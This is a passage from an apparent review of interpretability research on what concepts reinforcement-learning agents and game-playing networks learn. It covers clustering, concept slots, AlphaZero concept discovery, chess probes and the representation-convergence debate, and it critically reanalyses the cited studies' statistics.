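Clustering also starts from recorded activations, but it assigns each state to a single group. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a seven-by-seven board and used k-means to sort their activations into 64 clusters. K-means places 64 centres, assigns every activation vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. A new policy then learned to play from the cluster number alone. Pravetz calls the clusters "concepts" but identifies them only by number.

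To measure how much each cluster mattered, Pravetz replaced the policy's move with a random legal move whenever the game was in that cluster. The policy normally won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

| Cluster | Share of states | Drop in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 7.2 |

The most common cluster mattered far less than one that occurred half as often, so frequency is a poor guide to importance. But the drop only measures how much harm a random move does in those positions. C16 could be a recognisable type of position, or a mixture of unrelated positions where a bad move does a lot of harm.

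Pravetz also replaced the cluster number with a different one, which changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests, and concluded that the concepts cause the agent's decisions. But the policy's only information about the board is the cluster number and which moves are legal. Its move therefore changes whenever it picks different moves for the two clusters, which would also be true if the positions had been grouped arbitrarily.

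The high win rate is weak evidence too, because GnuGo plays badly on such a small board. Another policy in the study always chose the same action and still won 97.2% of its games. The clusters also depend on where k-means starts. Groupings from different random starts had an adjusted Rand index of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groups. Their normalised mutual information, another measure of overlap, was 0.59. Pravetz takes this as evidence of a stable underlying structure, but didn't test whether a cluster as important as C16 appears in every run.

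The method failed in Breakout, where the score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that k-means grouped similar frames together even when the ball was moving differently and the paddle had to move in opposite directions. States in the same cluster can therefore need different actions, even though their activations are similar.

### Clusters that people can describe

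Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, did give their clusters names. They studied agents in Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels, so that states with the same meaning can look different. A small network reduces each state's activations to a point on a plane, and the point belongs to the nearest of eight centres. The network and the centres train along with the policy:

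$$L = L_{RL} + f_{control}\big(500\, L_{map} + L_{centre}\big)$$

$L_{map}$ keeps states with similar activations close together on the plane, and $L_{centre}$ moves each centre towards its points. The factor $f_{control}$ grows from near 0 to 1 as the agent's scores improve. The policy also receives the cluster number.

The researchers then watched clips from each cluster and wrote descriptions. They described one cluster from Ninja, a game of jumping between ledges to reach a mushroom, as "walking on a ledge and preparing to jump to a higher one". Fifteen people watched clips from two of the three games and rated statements such as that the clips matched the descriptions. Average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 out of 5. Unlike Rogers and colleagues, the researchers didn't report ratings for shuffled descriptions, so it is hard to tell how specific the descriptions were.

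Zhang and colleagues had described one Ninja cluster as moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom, but this description turned out to be misleading. In one episode, the agent paced back and forth on a ledge with no mushroom in sight, and its states stayed in that cluster. They concluded that the cluster depended on the wall at the right edge, which is normally near the mushroom. The raters could have agreed with the original description and still been wrong about what the agent was responding to.

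The clusters Zhang and colleagues found are partly a product of their method, even if the agent already had some of the structure. They argue that agents naturally group states by meaning, but their plot of an ordinary agent's activations shows no clear clusters. Clear clusters appeared when they trained the agent with extra losses, which also pull states in the same cluster closer together. They chose eight clusters because most then had a single interpretation, though a few had two.

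### Concept slots in a team of agents

Sun and colleagues build unnamed concepts into the policy itself, as mentioned earlier. In *Escaping Local Views*, each agent's memory feeds 16 "concept slots". Slot $k$ computes a probability $p_k$ that its concept is present and two vectors of 16 numbers, one for presence and one for absence. Its output mixes the two:

$$c_k = p_k\, c_k^+ + (1 - p_k)\, c_k^-$$

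Three extra losses shape the slots. One trains a decoder $D$ to rebuild agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ from its concepts $c_i$:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(c_i) - o_i\|^2$$

Another compresses the whole team's concepts $c$ into a summary $z$ of 32 numbers and rebuilds the full state of the game, $s$, from it:

$$L_{state} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

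The third loss trains the network to predict the next concepts, and agents earn a bonus for reaching situations where that prediction fails. The summary $z$ determines how much weight each concept gets when an agent estimates the value of its actions.

The method matched or beat the alternatives in a food-gathering game and in StarCraft battles. On one very hard StarCraft map, it won more than 90% of battles, but without the exploration bonus its win rate leveled off much lower. Removing the observation loss hurt most on a different map. Because $z$ combines every agent's concepts, agents also receive information from their teammates. This may explain part of the method's advantage, especially in tests where each agent could see only a small area.

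These losses don't require each slot to stand for one fact, because a decoder can rebuild the observation even if every slot mixes several facts. After training, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as "enemy 1" or "own state". They then named the slots with an algorithm that matched each part to a different slot so as to maximize the total effect.

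This matching can produce misleading names. Suppose slot A has an effect of 10 on enemy 1 and 9 on enemy 2, while slot B has effects of 1 and 0.5. Matching A to enemy 1 and B to enemy 2 gives a total of 10.5, while the reverse gives 10. Slot B is therefore named "enemy 2", even though slot A affects that enemy's reconstruction 18 times as much.

To test whether the slots matter, the researchers fixed one slot's probability at 0 and ran each edit for ten battles against five enemies. The unedited team won every time.

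| Slot's name | Win rate with the slot fixed at 0 |
|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 |
| Own state | 0.00 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 |

The policy clearly uses some of the slots. But all five enemies are the same type of unit, so the slots' names don't explain why losing track of one enemy is fatal and losing track of another is not. To test the names, one could fix "enemy 3" at 0 and check whether agents ignore that enemy in particular. The best evidence for a name comes from one episode, in which the activity of the "enemy 1" slot decreased when that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died.

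### Subgoals that become actions

The unnamed concepts in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) are subgoals, such as "go to the blue cell". The researchers first trained a sequence model to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. They did this in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. They did not give the model a list of subgoals.

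They then froze the model and added a second network, the metacontroller. During training, it reads the model's activations for a whole episode and proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers at each step. A gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines whether the new code replaces the old one:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into a matrix $U_t$, which changes the model's activations $e_t$ to $e_t + U_t e_t$. The metacontroller learns to make the expert's actions more predictable, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry:

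$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\log p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and covariance of the distribution from which it draws the proposed code.

Without any labels, the gate learned to stay nearly shut, opening almost exactly when the expert switched to a new subgoal. This depended on freezing the sequence model. When the researchers trained both networks together, the gate usually opened just once, at the start.

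A higher-level policy was then trained by reinforcement learning to choose codes instead of individual movements. It kept each code until the gate opened again, and received a reward only for completing a new, longer sequence of cells. In the grid world, the test sequence had six subgoals of four kinds. If each code reliably carried out one kind of subgoal, choosing codes at random would succeed once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts. The original model, choosing one movement at a time, succeeded about once in a million attempts. The higher-level policy learned the tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning on reward did not learn them within a million episodes.

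The higher-level policy uses the codes as its actions, so they affect behaviour whether or not anyone has named them. To name them, the researchers recorded which codes were active when the robot reached each colour, then switched those codes on in new layouts. Switching them on partway through an episode raised the robot's success rate at reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The robot still missed the chosen colour most of the time, so "go to blue" describes a tendency more than a dependable command. The codes came from noisy random samples, which may have made them less reliable.

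The timing of the gate is stronger evidence, but it comes from tasks with unusually clear subgoals. Every expert sequence consisted of trips to a few coloured cells, and the researchers could compare the gate with the true subgoals because they had designed those subgoals.

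## Do the learned concepts match human categories?

An agent can act on a feature that people have named and tested, and still draw its boundary in a different place. The corridor where every locked door was red is the simplest case. "Matching" a human category could mean any of four things, and an agent may pass one of these tests while failing the others:

- *Familiar cases:* the agent's variable has the value a person would give it in situations like those in training. A variable that tracks redness passes this test for "locked".
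- *Unfamiliar cases:* the variable and the person still agree when the usual coincidences break, for example when a locked door is green.
- *Decisions:* the concept changes the agent's choices in the way it changes a person's. Faced with a locked door, a person may look for the key while the agent looks for another route.
- *Learnability:* if the agent has a category that people lack, they can learn it from examples and apply it to new ones.

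Most probing studies test only for concepts that people already have. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for human chess concepts and found many of them, although it was trained without any human games.

### Looking for concepts that people lack

AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may use some categories that no person uses. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such categories and teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activations.

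Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers instead compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers in a position with lines that it rates lower. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a worse line. The method looks for the smallest $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

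$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. As written, the formula allows $v = 0$, so a working version has to require some minimum difference between the lines.

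Suppose the activations are (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) in the preferred line and (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) in the worse one, and the scores must differ by at least 1. The lines differ by (0.5, −0.3, 0). The smallest solution is $v = (2, 0, 0)$, which uses only the first activation. Using only the second would require a weight of about −3.33, and the third can't help because it is the same in both lines.

The researchers added constraints from worse lines that branch off later from the preferred line. They also solved a version with the inequality reversed, to find plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

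To favour advanced concepts, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers also searched only two late layers, where positions from AlphaZero's games spanned slightly more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other).

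Each of those layers has 16,384 activations, probably far more than the number of constraints from one position, so a vector that satisfies the constraints will usually exist even if it doesn't represent a concept. Most of the evidence that these vectors represent concepts therefore has to come from what the researchers did next.

### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

Schut and colleagues first checked whether a weaker network, the student, could learn each concept. They collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same vector satisfied the inequalities. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on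 random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students improved faster on a concept when they trained on its prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that took 10,000 to 250,000 training steps in self-play. Keeping only the concepts that students could learn this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Students trained on the prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions. Part of the prototypes' benefit may therefore come from their being good training examples in general, rather than from the concept.

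The second filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main directions of variation among positions from human games, $u_i^h$, and among positions from AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$. They then measured how well $k$ directions of each kind could rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_\beta \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

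If $v$ has length one, and the human directions account for 60% of its squared length and AlphaZero's for 70%, the novelty score is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. A concept passed if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

A positive score means that the direction varies more in AlphaZero's games than in people's, but people may still have the concept. If grandmasters understand an idea but rarely reach a position where they can use it, it would also count as novel.

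### Four grandmasters

The researchers then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

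| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15.)

All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, that would happen one time in 16. Across the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but whole-number changes with this pattern can't give a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. A gain of that size is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is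 much weaker.

A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the experiment with student networks included a comparison with random positions. By the last round, the grandmasters had repeatedly seen AlphaZero reject the natural move, and a player who had learned only to distrust that move might have improved just as much. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. Each player studied different concepts, so testing them on one another's would have helped show whether the gains were specific to the concepts they had studied.

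In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. That trade is normally bad, and it would have lost here without the pawn move. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

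Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They describe it loosely as exploiting weaknesses to improve the placement of pieces. The players recognised the elements but called the way AlphaZero combined them "not natural". The researchers speculate that much of the difference between AlphaZero and human players lies in how it combines familiar ideas, giving less weight to material and switching more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, many of its concepts would pass the tests on familiar cases but fail the test on decisions. For example, AlphaZero's network values a queen at about nine pawns, as beginners learn to, but AlphaZero gives the queen up in positions where a grandmaster wouldn't consider it.

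### Human concepts on a shuffled board

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested unfamiliar cases in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. It learned by predicting the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions rather than by reinforcement learning. The study therefore can't show what a model learns from reward, but it is a useful test of the method.

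The researchers probed for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre. Most positions came from a standard test collection. They also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant whose shuffled starting positions make memorised openings useless.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes trained on standard chess. The "sparse" probe is a version of Schut and colleagues' method that uses labelled positions, and the other is an ordinary linear probe, logistic regression.

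| Concept | Sparse, standard | Sparse, Chess960 | Logistic, standard | Logistic, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing queenside pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing kingside pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

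The paper's text reports a drop of 10–20% on Chess960, but the drops in its own figures are mostly smaller. They range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across these two methods and a third, a small neural network, and only four of the 18 exceed 10 points. Accuracy on Chess960 stayed well above 50% for both linear methods.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding, but the drop is equally consistent with a fault in the probe. In standard chess, a knight outpost tends to occur with certain pawn structures and piece placements, and a probe trained there will give some weight to them. It will then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts the same way in both games. Training new probes on Chess960 should help separate these explanations, but there were only 40 positions per concept to train on, and the new probes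 often did worse than the ones trained on standard chess.

The best probes reached about 85% in the early layers but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The paper describes the later layers as "alien", but the drop could have more ordinary explanations. The last layers have to produce an evaluation of a move, and a concept that has already contributed to that evaluation needn't stay readable. Material, the most basic concept in chess, also became harder to read from AlphaZero's later blocks as training went on. The concept could also survive in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or at other positions in the input sequence, since both linear methods read the activations at only one position.

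The high early scores may also mean less than they seem to, because the network receives the move it is evaluating as part of its input. A probe for "advancing kingside pawns" could do well just by detecting a kingside pawn move, which takes no strategic insight. The main results don't include a probe on the raw input to rule this out.

### Why different learners might find the same concepts

Two hypotheses predict that capable agents will tend to share categories with each other, and perhaps with people. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, from 2021, starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, a gas pushes on a distant piston through its pressure, whatever each molecule is doing. Wentworth proposes that human concepts usually refer to summaries like pressure, and that a wide range of learners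 will find the same ones because they contain the information useful for predicting everything else.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the related claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Images and text are both products of the same world, so networks that model either one well should represent that world in similar ways. One of their arguments is that fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for one, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ.

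To measure similarity, they gave two networks the same items and compared each item's nearest neighbours. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of $k$ items that network A represents most similarly to item $i$, the overlap across $m$ items is

$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\big|$$

For example, if a picture's three nearest neighbours are a, b and c in one network and b, c and d in the other, the picture contributes 2/3 to the similarity score because the networks share two of the three neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than weak models did. Better language models also resembled vision models more when compared using pictures and their captions.

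Huh and colleagues found that models trained on images together with text matched language models especially closely, but the match weakened after further training on classifying images into fixed categories. This matters for agents with a single task. They also accept that differences in senses limit convergence. For example, a learner that can only touch objects cannot learn their colours.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) looks for a mathematical basis for the more modest claim that agents learning from similar data should share some internal structure.

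### What has converged?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree on what the models are converging towards. Several replies to Huh and colleagues argue that the models' representations have less in common than the hypothesis suggests.

Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected the similarity scores for matches that arise from pairing items at random. After the correction, the overlap of near neighbours still grew with model size, but a measure of the overall pattern of distances mostly no longer did. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the whole arrangement. Koepke and colleagues found that even the neighbour overlap fell sharply on larger sets of items. *What Converges in the Platonic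 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relations between items converge on a global scale, while exact distances converge much less.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that these studies disagree partly because they compare different shares of the items. Ten neighbours among 1,000 items are the closest 1%, while ten among 100,000 are the closest 0.01%. Matching the smaller share requires much finer distinctions, so some loss of overlap is expected. They also found a flaw in the evidence against global convergence. The score took the best match over all pairs of layers, and correcting such a score for chance can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation with model size of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They therefore regard global convergence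 as an open question.

None of these scores would show whether a network's category is the same as the human one. In the corridor with the red doors, a network that tracks "red" and one that tracks "locked" place the same doors close together, so their neighbour overlap is perfect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structure doesn't establish that two models represent the same thing, and that without a criterion for what a representation is about, a coincidental correlation can count as a shared concept under the hypothesis.

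A network may also track the right regularities without having a variable for each. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that deep networks often understand parts of a domain, meaning that they have an internal model of real patterns that supports reliable predictions. But their variables tend not to match the domain's natural ones, and their competence comes from many fragments that each work in a limited range of cases. For example, a door-opening agent might have one rule for doors on the left and another for doors at the end of a corridor, with no general variable for "locked". Human concepts would then describe its behaviour well in most places but fail without warning in others.

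Most of this evidence comes from models of images and text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested networks closer to agents, which predict what happens after an action in mazes and in tasks such as pushing a block or handling a rope. The predictors had the same design but received images through different vision encoders, which stayed fixed. During training, predictors with two quite different transformer encoders became more similar to a reference model in most tasks, but a predictor with ResNet, an older convolutional design, did not.

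ResNet's predictor was also the weakest in most tasks, which could explain why its representation was different. But in the point maze it succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 72% to 74% for three of the models that most resembled the reference, so similar competence didn't require a similar representation. All of these networks learned by prediction rather than from reward, which may matter a lot.

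### What reward doesn't pay for

A prediction task gives a network some reason to represent anything that affects what it will observe. An agent trained on reward, however, loses nothing by treating two situations alike if they call for the same action, so it may never form a human category that separates them. Recurrent agents discard some information about irrelevant variables, and the Hex agent, which received the same reward for slow wins as for fast ones, often filled dead cells (cells that cannot affect the outcome).

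Even the corridor doesn't require the two concepts people would use to describe it. The table gives the Q-values in cell 2 for each combination of lock and key, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Door | Agent has the key | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlocked | no | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| unlocked | yes | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| locked | yes | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| locked | no | 0.729 | 0.656 |

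The first three rows are identical, so an agent can act perfectly and predict every Q-value perfectly with a single concept, "I still have to fetch the key". It doesn't need to distinguish an unlocked door from a locked door whose key it holds. A person would find it odd to group these two together, because people also lock doors at night to keep burglars out and lend keys to friends.

More tasks would push the agent towards the human categories. If it also earned a reward for returning the key to a hook, it would have to know whether it was holding the key, whatever the state of the door. As a rough model, suppose an environment has ten facts and each task depends on two random ones. One task gives the agent a reason to track 20% of the facts, while ten tasks give it a reason to track $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89% on average. The argument from reward and the argument of Huh and colleagues are therefore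 compatible. Agents with few tasks should be freer to form their own categories than agents with many, though even an agent with many tasks won't learn a distinction that affects none of them.

*On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) develops a similar idea for agents that have to interact. It examines which differences between their representations the agents must resolve to earn the reward, and which they can leave unresolved. The agents need less agreement to act successfully than to translate one agent's representation completely into the other's.

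### One maze, two ways of grouping it

If a task and its reward determined an agent's concepts, two agents that had mastered the same task should group the task's states in the same way. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) tested this in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. Their agents saw a maze from above and had to make six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. One agent learned with DQN, a form of Q-learning, and the other with PPO. Their networks were identical except for the output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

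The researchers compared two ways of grouping states. States share a *policy symmetry* if the best action is the same in both. They share a *task symmetry* if swapping them, along with the corresponding actions, leaves the task unchanged. Formally, a symmetry $g$ has to preserve every transition probability and reward:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = P(g(s') \mid g(s), g(a)), \qquad R(s,a) = R(g(s), g(a))$$

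In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right cells are mirror images, each one step from the goal. They share a task symmetry, although the best move is right from the top left cell and up from the bottom right cell.

Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar the agents' activations were for pairs of states. In the DQN agent, pairs related by a task symmetry had similar activations, and pairs with the same best action mostly didn't. In the PPO agent, it was the other way round. The two groups overlap too little to explain PPO's result, since only 5% of the pairs with the same best action are also related by a task symmetry.

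The difference fits what each method learns. DQN has to predict values, which are the same for mirror-image states, while PPO mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions. The two methods also collect experience differently, so the researchers trained a third agent that learns values, like DQN, but only from its current policy's experience, like PPO. It grouped states as DQN did, so the learning objective is probably the cause. But in this maze, states with the same value are mostly mirror images of each other, so the DQN agent may have grouped states by their distance from the goal without representing the symmetry.

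Similar patterns appeared in CartPole and Pong, though the signal for mirror images was weaker, especially in Pong. The groupings may also affect how well an agent transfers to a new game. When moved between Atari games, DQN agents mostly benefited from their earlier training, while PPO agents gained little or got worse. DQN clearly failed only when moving from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes. These results come from three runs per condition, and DQN differs from PPO in other ways that could affect transfer.

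The study compares the agents with mathematical groupings, not with people, but both groupings are easy to put into words. "One turn from the goal" describes the DQN agent's categories fairly well, and "turn left here" describes the PPO agent's. A person walking through the maze would recognise and could use either. The two agents had the same task and observations and were equally successful, but the training method determined which kind of category each one formed.
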